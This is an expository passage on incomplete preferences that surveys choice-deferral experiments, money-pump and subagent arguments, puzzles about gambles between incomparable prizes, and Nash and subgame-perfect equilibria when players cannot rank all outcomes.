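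In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with real headsets that had similar prices but different features. Subjects saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets that can be made from a set of five. One group had to choose from every menu. The other group could answer "I'm not choosing now", but paid £1 in one experiment and 50p in the other if that menu later determined their reward. About 35 per cent of this second group deferred at least once, and those who did deferred on nearly half of the menus.

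Indifference explains this poorly, because an indifferent person has no reason to pay to put off choosing. Some subjects in the £1 experiment may have paid for information, since they could try the headsets before their final choice. But subjects in the 50p experiment learned nothing new by waiting and deferred about as often, which suggests that information was not the main reason, although the lower price complicates the comparison. The £1 experiment also included menus with only one headset, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 subjects who deferred even on those. People evidently have other reasons for deferring, or misunderstand what it does.

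Costa-Gomes and colleagues also asked whether people contradict themselves less when they don't have to choose. Of those who could defer, 71 per cent made choices that fitted a single ranking, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose every time. But people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Subtracting the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus gives 61 and 57 per cent, which removes most of the difference.

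A comparison within the group that had to choose every time avoids this problem. Costa-Gomes and colleagues gave everyone a questionnaire about how hard they find decisions in general. Among those who had to choose, 70 per cent of the subjects with the lowest indecisiveness scores were consistent, compared with 47 per cent of those with the highest. We would expect this if indecisive people pick without a preference when they have to choose.

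Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise, and another paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. Subjects could rank either gamble above the other, rank them equally, or say that they didn't know. To give subjects a reason to answer carefully, Nielsen and Rigotti used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, then paid some subjects according to what the estimate implied about a question the subject had not faced. The estimate ignored "don't know" answers.

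In the experiment, 39 per cent of subjects said "I don't know" at least once, but subjects gave that answer in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Those who gave it did so an average of 3.3 times in 50. This suggests that many of the subjects had gaps in their preferences, but few had a large number of them.

Subjects in Nielsen and Rigotti's study seemed to distinguish "I don't know" from "exactly the same". When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent reported a tie and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. Subjects also tended to report ties between gambles with similar payments and to say "I don't know" about gambles with very different payments.

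Nielsen and Rigotti then asked whether the gaps came from subjects' uncertainty about the odds or about how much risk they wanted to take. Of the subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. Among new subjects who were told the exact probability, 37 per cent did. Nielsen and Rigotti concluded that imprecise tastes were the main source of the gaps.

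But people can also say "I don't know" because they lack information. In a further experiment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payments. They asked, for example, about two gambles that both paid $14 if the word was not a verb, but paid different unknown amounts if it was. Here 36 per cent of subjects said "I don't know", although presumably all of them wanted whichever unknown amount was larger. In the main experiment, subjects could see the payments, so they didn't lack that information. They could still have been unsure of their own attitude to risk, and with this design researchers can't distinguish that uncertainty from having no settled attitude.

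The same subjects also compared the gambles without the option to report a tie or say "I don't know". In 14 per cent of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps in their preferences that the subjects had missed. Ninety-five per cent of subjects reversed at least once, but random slips could explain that, because each subject stated a strict preference in about 45 comparisons and a 14 per cent slip rate would produce at least one reversal for almost everyone. Stronger evidence is that subjects reversed most often on the comparisons where other subjects said "I don't know", although people may also make more mistakes when a comparison is hard.

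### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, offered subjects a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds. Subjects could also let a random device choose for them. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half the subjects used the device more than once. Someone who was indifferent at one set of odds should prefer the lottery when its odds improve, so subjects who used the device at several different odds again failed to respond to small improvements.

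However, some people may like randomising. Cettolin and Riedl found in a further experiment that about a third of the people who used the device repeatedly were always willing to pay a little for it, which suggests that they liked randomising. Half were never willing to pay, and Cettolin and Riedl took this as a sign of incomplete preferences.

A person with complete preferences can also have a good reason to randomise. Suppose you can bet on which of two shapes is larger and you have no idea. If you toss a fair coin to choose your bet, you will win with probability one half whichever shape is larger. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may prefer this to either bet. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports an experiment designed to separate such hedging from incompleteness. In each of 12 rounds, 218 subjects could bet on either shape or randomise between the bets.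 For each bet, they also said how high the chance of winning a lottery would have to be for them to prefer the lottery, giving either a single number or a range.

Halevy and colleagues worked out which combinations of answers are possible for someone with complete preferences, including someone who hedges. For example, no such person would give a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets and then randomise evenly between them. Subjects randomised in 63 per cent of rounds. In 32 per cent of those rounds, they were indifferent, valuing both bets at exactly one half. In another 38 per cent, their answers were consistent with hedging. In the remaining 30 per cent, their answers did not fit any complete preferences in the broad class that Halevy and colleagues considered. This share was 26 per cent in the harder rounds among subjects who had passed three easy checks, so carelessness does not explain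 most of these answers.

Two of the rounds show the difference between indifference and incompleteness especially clearly. One round had two squares of nearly equal area, and the other had two rectangles. Subjects were about equally good at finding the larger shape, with 58 per cent correct for squares and 55 per cent for rectangles. But half of them valued both bets at exactly one half for the squares, compared with only 18 per cent for the rectangles. They gave a range for at least one bet 32 per cent of the time with squares and 54 per cent with rectangles. Squares differ only in side length, but one rectangle can be taller and narrower than another, so comparing rectangles means weighing height against width.

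Everyone in this experiment wanted more money, so the gaps were in their judgments of which shape was larger, not in their preferences. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases like Ana's, in which someone knows exactly what the outcomes contain and still can't rank them.

In other experiments, people behave much as the standard theory predicts. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), 138 subjects could pick more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, typically one with several ties.

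Together, the experiments are good evidence that some people have gaps in their preferences that are not ties. They are much weaker evidence of whether a preference is missing or the person hasn't discovered it yet.

### The money pump

Aumann also asked whether people with incomplete preferences are irrational. Those who think so usually argue that such people can be led through a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them worse off by their own standards.

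Suppose Ana has (4, 1), with money first and free time second as before. She prefers (4, 1) to (3, 1), but she can't compare either of them with (1, 3). She knows she will face the following choices.

```
Choice 1
├── keep (4, 1)
└── swap it for (1, 3) ── Choice 2
                          ├── keep (1, 3)
                          └── swap it for (3, 1)
```

Ana may make both swaps, since each time she does not prefer what she has to what she is offered. She then has (3, 1), when she could have kept (4, 1) by doing nothing. Bales and colleagues describe a version that repeats. The trader offers a swap to something incomparable, then a slightly better version of it for ten cents, and then a swap back to the original. Each round costs another ten cents.

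The argument assumes that Ana may take any option as long as nothing else available is better. Under that assumption, her preferences allow the losing swaps but don't require them. In the money pump against cyclic preferences, by contrast, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each trade because they prefer what they get, and can stop only by acting against a preference. Ana can refuse either swap without acting against any of her preferences.

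She can also protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up (4, 1), she refuses (3, 1) and keeps (1, 3).

If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming, this policy never makes her act against a preference. Suppose it did. She has turned down A and now faces B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A, but she prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Both options are therefore worse than A, and since she knew they were coming, she would have kept A. If she doesn't know what offers are coming, she may end up worse off, but so may someone with complete preferences who gives up something valuable just before its price rises.

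One objection is that Ana's past shouldn't affect her decision, because her choice between (1, 3) and (3, 1) is the same whether or not she once had (4, 1). Bales and colleagues mention philosophers who think rational people can commit themselves to plans, and economists and philosophers have long argued over whether it makes sense to stick to a plan you would rather abandon. But Ana would not rather abandon hers, because she has no preference between the two options. She therefore gives up nothing by basing her choice on her history. The policy does require her to remember what she turned down, which someone with a complete ranking doesn't need to do.

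The theorems usually cited don't show that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will lose out in this way, though some writers claim they do. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes completeness as an axiom and isn't about losses. Dutch book theorems do show that some people will accept bets that lose for certain, but the fault is in their degrees of belief, not their preferences. The complete class theorem of statistics shows that, under certain conditions, every plan that no other plan beats maximises expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. A case for completeness therefore needs a further premise about how people with gaps in their preferences would choose, and Ana's policy shows that they don't have to choose badly.

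### Would it pay to fill the gaps?

Avoiding losses may not be enough if someone with a complete ranking would make gains that Ana misses. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences do miss such gains, and so have a reason to complete their preferences. They were responding partly to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had proposed designing AI systems with incomplete preferences so that people can shut them down.

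In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. The numbers are the friends' utilities.

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't compare anchovy with either. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. Both would gain if each sometimes gave up his veto.

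Suppose they get one offer per evening. In a hundred evenings, they expect to have mushroom and be offered anchovy on 20, and to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni on 40. They agree that John will always allow the first swap, and that David will allow the second with probability one half. On average, they then swap mushroom for anchovy on 20 evenings and anchovy for pepperoni on another 20. They eat anchovy as often as before, but eat pepperoni on 20 more evenings and mushroom on 20 fewer. Each of them gains 2 units on 20 evenings and loses 1 on another 20.

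Wentworth and Lorell show that such an agreement is available whenever an agent prefers B to A and can't compare C with either, at least if the relevant trades come up. The small-improvement argument describes the same pattern. If the pattern never occurs, the gaps in the agent's preferences can be treated as ties and a utility function exists. Their argument also applies to a single person, since someone who accepts only trades that are better in every respect behaves like a committee whose members all have vetoes. Ana could be treated as a committee of two, with one member who wants money and another who wants free time.

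Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several weaknesses in their own argument. Their committee considers the future when it signs the agreement but ignores it when it trades. This makes sense if someone else designs the agent in advance, but less sense if the agent plans for itself. John and David may also disagree about which offers are likely, and then may not find probabilities they both accept.

A more basic reply is that the loss comes from refusing every trade between incomparable options, which incomplete preferences don't require. An agent could accept some of these trades at random, in the same proportions as the agreement, without coming to prefer anchovy to mushroom. This wouldn't complete its preferences, even in practice, because it would change the proportions if the offers became more or less frequent, while someone who preferred anchovy to mushroom would go on accepting every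 such trade.

Some people would also refuse to fill the gaps in their preferences. Before having children, a person may have no preference among the children they might have. Once they have a child, they would not exchange it for another possible child and a dollar, and would not want to become someone who would. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that losing a child is a different outcome from never having had that child. That is true, but then we can't tell whether an agent is missing a gain until we know how the agent describes the outcomes.

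Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't determine which complete ranking the agent should adopt. Wentworth and Lorell leave that to bargaining among the committee's members. So the argument gives a theorist no reason to attribute any particular utility function to Ana.

### Gambles between incomparable prizes

Incomplete preferences cause more trouble when outcomes are uncertain. The philosopher Caspar Hare discovered a puzzle called opaque sweetening. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed envelopes contains (4, 1) and which contains (1, 3). Someone then adds one unit of money to the right-hand envelope, whatever is in it. Ana must choose an envelope without knowing how the coin landed.

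| | Left envelope | Right envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | (4, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Tails | (1, 3) | (5, 1) |

There is a good argument that Ana should take the right envelope. It gives her an even chance of (5, 1) or (2, 3). A gamble that paid (5, 1) on heads and (2, 3) on tails would give her the same chances, and that gamble is better than the left envelope however the coin lands. If she cares only about the chances of each prize, she should like the right envelope as much as that gamble.

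But there is also a good argument that she may take the left one. If she knew the coin had landed heads, she would have no preference between (4, 1) and (2, 3). If she knew it had landed tails, she would have no preference between (1, 3) and (5, 1). Since she would have no preference whichever way it landed, it seems odd to say that she must have one now.

Hare leans towards prospectism, on which an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of completing the agent's preferences. Every completion ranks (5, 1) above (4, 1) and (2, 3) above (1, 3), so the right envelope always has the higher expected utility, and prospectism requires Ana to take it. Bales and colleagues reject prospectism for this reason. They defend Competitiveness, on which an option is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than those of the alternatives.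 This allows Ana to take the left envelope.

Lederman shows that Competitiveness has a serious drawback. Mira values each extra marble or matchstick equally and doesn't mind risk. She can play one of two games, both decided by the same coin toss. In the matchstick game, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, for an average gain of zero. In the marble game, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, for an average gain of one marble. She should be indifferent between the matchstick game and not playing, and she should prefer the marble game to not playing. She should therefore prefer the marble game to the matchstick game.

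But if the coin lands heads, choosing the marble game leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles than choosing the matchstick game, and she has no preference between those outcomes. If it lands tails, she has four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks, and plausibly she has no preference there either. So Competitiveness permits the matchstick game, even though each game involves only one kind of good and is easy to evaluate on its own.

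Lederman also gives a puzzle that does not depend on which prize goes with which side of the coin. In his Hard Game, Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles on heads, and loses two matchsticks and gains four marbles on tails. She does not prefer either result to what she has now, so it seems she shouldn't prefer the game to what she has now either. The principle behind this, which Lederman calls Negative Dominance, is that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second.

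However, two other plausible principles, independence and the principle that she should value a gamble on only one kind of good at its average, imply that she should prefer the game. The proof uses a four-sided die. Each pair below gives the change in Mira's matchsticks and then the change in her marbles.

| Die | Original game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| One | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Two | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
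| Three | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Four | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

The original game combines a fair gamble on matchsticks with a fair gamble on marbles. Mira is indifferent between each gamble and what she has, so by independence she is indifferent between the original game and what she has. The improved game is better on two and four and the same otherwise, so she prefers it to what she has.

We can also group the improved game's results differently. Results two and three both give her four marbles, with an even chance of losing four matchsticks or none. She values that gamble at its average, (−2, 4). Results one and four both give her four matchsticks, with an even chance of losing four marbles or none, which she values at (4, −2). By independence, the improved game is as good for her as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. So she should prefer the Hard Game to what she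 has, although she prefers neither of its prizes to what she has.

One way out is to give up Negative Dominance and say that Mira should play. We get this result if we represent her preferences with a set of utility functions and let her prefer a gamble when it has higher expected utility on every function. Suppose each function counts a matchstick as 1 and a marble as some number between 1/3 and 3. If a marble counts as 1/3, the two prizes are worth about 3.3 and −0.7. If it counts as 3, they are worth −2 and 10. Each prize is worse than nothing at some weights, but the game's average value is positive at every weight because any loss from one prize is smaller than the gain from the other.

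Lederman is not fully satisfied with this answer. Suppose we offer Mira a choice between what she has and the two prizes, and she can't decide. If we then offer to toss a coin to decide which prize she would get, she is supposed to accept at once, even though she doesn't care about coin tosses for their own sake. Lederman therefore develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence, but doubts that this is right either. Denying that Mira may value goods evenly and be neutral about risk doesn't help enough, because Lederman has versions of the result that need only weaker assumptions.

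The remaining way to avoid the conflict is to require rational preferences to be complete. If a marble has a single fixed value for Mira, she prefers the Hard Game only if she also prefers at least one of its prizes. This is a better argument for completeness than the money pump, because a policy about past options doesn't help with a single gamble. But Mira would have to invent an exchange rate between marbles and matchsticks to keep all three principles about gambles. It seems more reasonable to give up one of the principles. Judging Ben's mixed strategies by average money and average free time, as Ana did earlier, means giving up Negative Dominance, and someone who keeps that principle would have to evaluate mixed strategies in another way.

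## Which outcomes are stable when players cannot rank everything?

An outcome is stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player would strictly prefer the result of switching alone. We can check this even though Ana has gaps in her preferences. At full/market she gets (4, 1), with money listed first. A half day would give her (1, 2), which she doesn't prefer, and staying home would cut Ben's utility from 2 to 1, so full/market is an equilibrium. Half/home is also an equilibrium, because a full day would give Ana (2, 0), which she doesn't prefer to (1, 3), and Ben would lose 1 by switching. The other two outcomes are not equilibria, since Ben would gain by switching.

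Osborne and Rubinstein's stricter condition also fails when a player could deviate to an outcome she cannot rank against the current one. Ana never ranks a full day against a half day, so her game has no equilibrium under this condition. Theorists who study incomplete preferences therefore generally use the weaker condition, but they usually find that too many outcomes satisfy it.

### Several utility functions instead of one

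Two functions, one for money and one for free time, represent Ana's ranking of outcomes. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, a 2001 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2004, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed when a set of functions can do the same for lotteries. Suppose someone's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence. Suppose they are also continuous, which here means that if L ≿ M holds for pairs of lotteries that get closer and closer to some final pair, it holds for the final pair too. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries L and M,

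L ≿ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M for every u in U.

If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough, and the result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

The proof is easiest to follow when there are finitely many outcomes. A lottery is then a list of probabilities, and moving from M to L changes that list in some direction. Independence implies that if one shift of probability is an improvement, so is any shift in the same direction, whatever its size or starting point. Two improvements in a row also make an improvement. The improving directions therefore form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the intersection of a set of half-spaces, each containing exactly the shifts that don't lower the expected value of some utility function. Those functions make up U. For someone with complete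 preferences, the cone is itself a half-space, unless they are indifferent between all lotteries.

Aumann's 1962 theory used a single utility function. If a person strictly prefers L to M, then L has higher expected utility, but L can have higher expected utility even if the person does not prefer it. The sum of Ana's money and free time is such a function, since it puts full/market above half/home although she does not prefer it. Aumann published a correction in 1964 because Theorem B in the original paper was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as they do for Ana, or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original one. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction.

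### Shapley's and Bade's theorems

Lloyd Shapley studied games with several payoffs per player in 1959. His motivation, quoted in Hamel and Löhne's *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (2017), was that payoffs may consist of things like men, ships and money whose relative values nobody can determine. In Shapley's games, Row gives Column a bundle of goods. Row wants to give less of each good and Column wants to receive more of each, but neither has a view on how much one good is worth in terms of another.

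Shapley proved that a pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium of such a game if and only if each player can attach positive weights to the goods that make their strategy a best reply in terms of the weighted total. The two players may need different weights, in which case the weighted game is no longer zero-sum.

Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, extended this result well beyond zero-sum games. A completion of a game G is a game G′ with the same players and strategies, in which a completion of each player's preferences replaces the originals. Bade's theorem is that

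equilibria of G = all the equilibria of all the completions G′, taken together.

One half of the proof relies on completions keeping every strict preference. If Ana prefers a deviation in the original game, she still prefers it in the completed game. So if no player has a preferred deviation in the completed game, no player has one in the original game.

For the other half, we start with an equilibrium of the original game and consider one of its players. Some of the outcomes this player could reach by deviating may be incomparable with the equilibrium outcome, but none is preferred to it. We rank the equilibrium outcome above all the incomparable ones. This creates no cycle, because a cycle would require the player to have already ranked one of those outcomes at least as high as the equilibrium outcome, which would make the two comparable. We can fill the remaining gaps using Szpilrajn's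 1930 theorem that every partial order extends to a complete one. Andrikopoulos (2017), in *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, points out that an outcome with nothing above it can keep that position in the extended order. Doing this for every player gives a completed game with the same equilibrium.

Completions always exist as rankings, and in a finite game every complete ranking of the outcomes has a utility function. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2024), in *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences*, object that the completions exist only under strong conditions. This is a fair worry in infinite games if each completion must have a utility function, since some complete rankings have none, as with the version of Ana who always puts money first.

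Weights are easier to work with than arbitrary completions, but they require more assumptions. If several functions represent a player's preferences, any sum of them with positive weights keeps all the strict preferences, so an equilibrium of the game played with such sums is also an equilibrium of the original game. To guarantee that this method finds every equilibrium, Bade assumes that the functions are concave, which means that each function's value at a strategy halfway between two others is at least the average of its values at those two. The functions meet this condition automatically for mixed strategies if players judge those strategies by their average values.

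### Solving Ana and Ben's game

Ana's preferences can be completed without ties in six ways, and in four of them both full/market and half/home are equilibria. Only full/market is an equilibrium if she ranks both full-day outcomes above both half-day outcomes, and only half/home is under the reverse ranking. At least one of the two is an equilibrium in every completion, because ruling out both would require Ana to rank half/market above full/market and full/home above half/home, which would form a cycle with her existing preferences.

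Now let w be the weight on money and 1 − w the weight on free time. Ana's weighted payoffs are as follows.

| | Ben goes to the market | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Ana works a full day | 1 + 3w | 2w |
| Ana works a half day | 2 − w | 3 − 2w |

If Ben goes to the market, the full day is better for her when w is above 1/4. If he stays home, the half day is better for her when w is below 3/4. This gives three ranges for w: below 1/4, between 1/4 and 3/4, and above 3/4.

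| Weight on money | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | half/home |
| Between 1/4 and 3/4 | full/market and half/home |
| Above 3/4 | full/market |

Mixed strategies add infinitely many equilibria. Let p be the probability that Ana works a full day and q the probability that Ben goes to the market. Whatever q is, raising p gives Ana more money on average but less free time, so she never prefers one value of p to another. Only Ben's preferences restrict the equilibria. He gets 1 + p on average from the market and 2 − p from staying home, so he prefers the market if p is above 1/2.

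| Ana's probability of a full day | Ben's probability of going to the market |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 0 |
| Exactly 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | 1 |

These equilibria form a continuous path from half/home to full/market. Each weight w strictly between 1/4 and 3/4 gives one equilibrium on the middle stretch of the path, where q = (3 − 4w)/2. The two modellers made conflicting predictions, q = 1/2 and q = 5/6, because they used different weights, w = 1/2 and w = 1/3. Without a weight, both predictions are equilibria, and so is every point between them.

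The prediction is very weak. It excludes some combinations, such as Ana certainly working a full day while Ben certainly stays home. But every probability of Ana working a full day occurs in some equilibrium, and so does every probability of Ben going to the market. In one equilibrium, Ben stays home and Ana tosses a coin to decide whether to work a full day, so half the time they end up at full/home, a combination that is not an equilibrium when chosen for certain.

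Hamel and Löhne describe the same problem in Shapley's games, where the theorem replaces one game with infinitely many weighted games and usually leaves too many candidate solutions. One response is to impose further conditions on equilibria, such as perfection, which requires an equilibrium to survive small mistakes by the players. According to a review of *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, Bade hints that this approach is less promising than one would hope.

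### Equilibria that no weights can find

Comparing outcomes by weighted totals can miss equilibria in pure strategies. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) gives an example in which a player with two goals can choose between (4, 4), (3, 6) and (6, 3) once the opponent's action is fixed. None of the three is better than another on both goals, so (4, 4) is as stable as the others. But its weighted total is at least as high as that of (3, 6) only if the weight on the first goal is at least 2/3, and at least as high as that of (6, 3) only if that weight is at most 1/3, so no weight makes (4, 4) a best choice.

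If the player may randomise, (4, 4) stops being an equilibrium, because a coin toss between (3, 6) and (6, 3) averages 4.5 on each goal, which beats 4 on both. With ordinary utilities, a pure equilibrium always remains an equilibrium when players may randomise.

Whether this is a good reason to abandon (4, 4) depends on the dispute about gambles between incomparable prizes, because the player would be choosing a gamble instead of (4, 4) while preferring neither of its prizes to (4, 4). Lederman's Negative Dominance forbids that choice, so someone who accepts the principle can keep the pure equilibrium.

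Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues find the same pattern in a two-firm market (a duopoly). Each firm chooses low, medium or high output and cares about both profit and revenue, perhaps because its owners want profit and its managers want sales. Medium output gives the first firm more of both than its other options, whatever the second firm does. When the first firm chooses medium output, the second firm faces these results.

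| Second firm's output | Profit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.18 | 6.0 |
| Medium | 2.76 | 6.4 |
| High | 2.04 | 7.5 |

More output always means more revenue and less profit, so all three choices are equilibria. But no weighting of revenue and profit would lead the second firm to choose medium output. Medium output does at least as well as low output only if the weight on revenue is at least 3.55 times the weight on profit, and at least as well as high output only if it is at most 0.65 times. Economists who model such firms by adding up weighted objectives would therefore never find the medium-output equilibrium.

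Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues recover medium output as the best choice by giving the firm a target for each objective and scoring each choice by its worse result relative to target. They call this strategic completion. With targets of 2.76 for profit and 6.4 for revenue, medium output scores 0, while low output falls 0.4 short on revenue and high output falls 0.72 short on profit. The scores need to match a player's preferences only in comparisons between the equilibrium and that player's own deviations from it, because no other comparisons affect whether it is an equilibrium.

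Their method finds every equilibrium of this kind but doesn't narrow them down. The targets in the example are the profit and revenue from medium output, and targets set at the results of low or high output would favour those outputs instead. The method can predict an outcome only if something outside the game, such as last year's results, sets the targets.

### What happens when players fill some of their gaps

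Refining preferences can remove equilibria but can't add any. If Ana strictly prefers a deviation now, she will still prefer it after she adds more rankings, so an unstable outcome stays unstable. A stable outcome may become unstable if her new rankings place a deviation above it.

A new ranking does not always change which outcomes are stable. If Ana decides that she prefers full/market to half/market, she has a reason to stay at full/market, and both pure equilibria remain. If she instead decides that she prefers half/market to full/market, she has a reason to leave full/market, and only half/home survives. This second preference also completes her ranking, because she already prefers half/home to half/market and full/market to full/home.

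She can also narrow the predictions without completing her ranking. Suppose she decides, perhaps through conversation, that a unit of free time is worth more than one unit of money but less than two. Her possible weights on money then lie strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. Both pure equilibria remain, but in every mixed equilibrium Ben goes to the market with a probability strictly between 1/2 and 5/6.

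*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the one-way effect of refinement to keep autonomous vehicles within the law. In a posetal game (from "poset", short for partially ordered set), each player has several objectives, some of which take priority over others. A plan is at least as good as another if, for every objective on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-priority one.

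In one example, two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Avoiding a collision has the highest priority, so any plan that avoids one is better than any plan that causes one. Keeping a safe distance and staying inside the permitted area matter less, and neither has priority over the other. A plan that keeps a safe distance by leaving the permitted area therefore can't be ranked against one that stays inside but has the robots pass too close.

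Traffic laws often leave this kind of gap. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea apply to pairs of vessels, so a vessel can owe conflicting duties to two others at once. It may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it while turning to starboard for one crossing its path. Lercher and colleagues derive a partial ranking from the law and let each vessel's operator refine it with private aims, such as saving fuel. As long as the operators never override a priority set by the law, every equilibrium of the refined game is also an equilibrium of the game based on the law alone. This holds even if the operators don't reveal their aims.

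In tests on seven encounters with two to four vessels, the vessels broke rules only when conflicting legal duties of higher or incomparable priority forced them to, or when no available manoeuvre could avoid the violation. Several legal equilibria can exist at once, so the vessels also need a public criterion for choosing among them. In Ana's game, too, the players may still need to coordinate their choice after refinement.

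### Does an equilibrium always exist?

Refinement can also remove every pure equilibrium. If Ben's utilities are swapped, he wants to stay home when Ana works a full day and go to the market when she works a half day. The pure equilibria are then full/home and half/market. But if Ana starts ranking outcomes by the sum of her money and free time, she will want a half day when Ben stays home and a full day when he goes to the market. At every outcome, one of them then wants to switch, so no pure equilibrium is left.

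Finite games always have an equilibrium in mixed strategies if players judge lotteries by the averages of finitely many payoffs. Adding up each player's payoffs with any positive weights gives a game with one payoff per player, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. This is also an equilibrium of the original game, because any switch a player strictly preferred would raise their weighted sum.

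In 1974, Andreu Mas-Colell showed that a competitive market economy can have an equilibrium even if consumers' preferences are neither complete nor transitive. A year later, Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein proved a similar result for a broad class of games. They assumed that each player chooses from a closed and bounded set of strategies that contains every mixture of its members. They also assumed that strict preferences still hold after small enough changes in anyone's strategy, and that no strategy is a mixture of strategies the player prefers to it.

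Shafer and Sonnenschein's proof replaces utility with a different number. For each possible deviation, they measure how far the situation would have to change before the player no longer preferred it. This number is positive if the player prefers the deviation and zero otherwise. Each player then moves towards the deviations with the highest numbers, and a fixed-point theorem yields a combination of strategies at which this process can stop. If some player still had a preferred deviation there, that player's current strategy would be a mixture of strategies they preferred to it, which the last condition excludes. The number plays the same role as the size of each player's gain from switching in Nash's proof, but it doesn't require a ranking of all outcomes.

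The condition on mixtures fails for a player who would rather have either of two options for certain than toss a coin between them. The theorem therefore does not guarantee an equilibrium when players judge gambles this way.

### Taking turns

When players move in turn, incomplete preferences can make backward induction fail. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, gives a counterexample with one player and three outcomes, where the player can rank only two of the outcomes against each other. The example below restates it with Ana's bundles.

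```
Choice 1
├── take (3, 1)
└── continue ── Choice 2
               ├── take (4, 1)
               └── take (1, 3)
```

Backward induction starts with choice 2. Ana has no preference there, so suppose she would take (1, 3). At choice 1 she then has no preference between (3, 1) and (1, 3), so she may take (3, 1). But she could have had (4, 1), which she prefers to (3, 1). Each choice was permissible given what she would do later, but the whole plan was not. In the money pump, by contrast, looking ahead was enough to protect her because the better bundle was available at the first choice.

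Le Roux solves this by completing the preferences before starting. There are three ways to place (1, 3) relative to the other two bundles without ties, and Ana doesn't take (3, 1) in any of them. The result is always a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies from which no player would prefer to deviate at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. It remains one when the added rankings are removed, since players then have fewer reasons to deviate.

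Le Roux used this to prove that every finite turn-based game without chance events has a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if no player's strict preferences form a cycle. The condition is necessary because a player with cyclic preferences who had to choose once among the outcomes in the cycle would prefer some other outcome to whichever one they chose. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that equilibria also exist in a class of two-player games where players take turns moving around a network and have incomplete preferences over goals such as visiting one place before another.

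However, completing the preferences first does not find every subgame perfect equilibrium. Suppose Ben moves first and expects Ana to work a half day if he goes to the market and a full day if he stays home. He gets 1 either way, so he may go to the market. Ana does not prefer her other option after either move, so these strategies are subgame perfect. But no completion supports both of her responses, because she would have to rank half/market at least as high as full/market and full/home at least as high as half/home, which again creates a cycle. The players end up at half/market although both prefer half/home. Bade's theorem still holds for Nash equilibria here, because the completion then has to support only the response Ana actually makes.

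### Why stay at an equilibrium?

Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015), in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, object to the idea of equilibrium for players with incomplete preferences because a player who prefers no other strategy may still have no reason to stay with the current one. At full/market, Ben has a reason to go to the market if he expects Ana to work a full day. But Ana's preferences give him no reason to expect that, because she would be just as willing to work a half day.

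Kokkala and colleagues therefore ask only which strategies a player could reasonably choose. Each player considers some of the opponent's strategies possible, without assigning them probabilities. A player rejects a strategy only if another one leads to a preferred outcome against every opposing strategy they consider possible. A strategy is rationalizable if a player could still choose it when all players reason this way and know that the others do too. In a finite game, one can find these strategies by deleting rejected strategies, then repeating the process with those that remain until there are no more to delete. Each player always has at least one strategy left.

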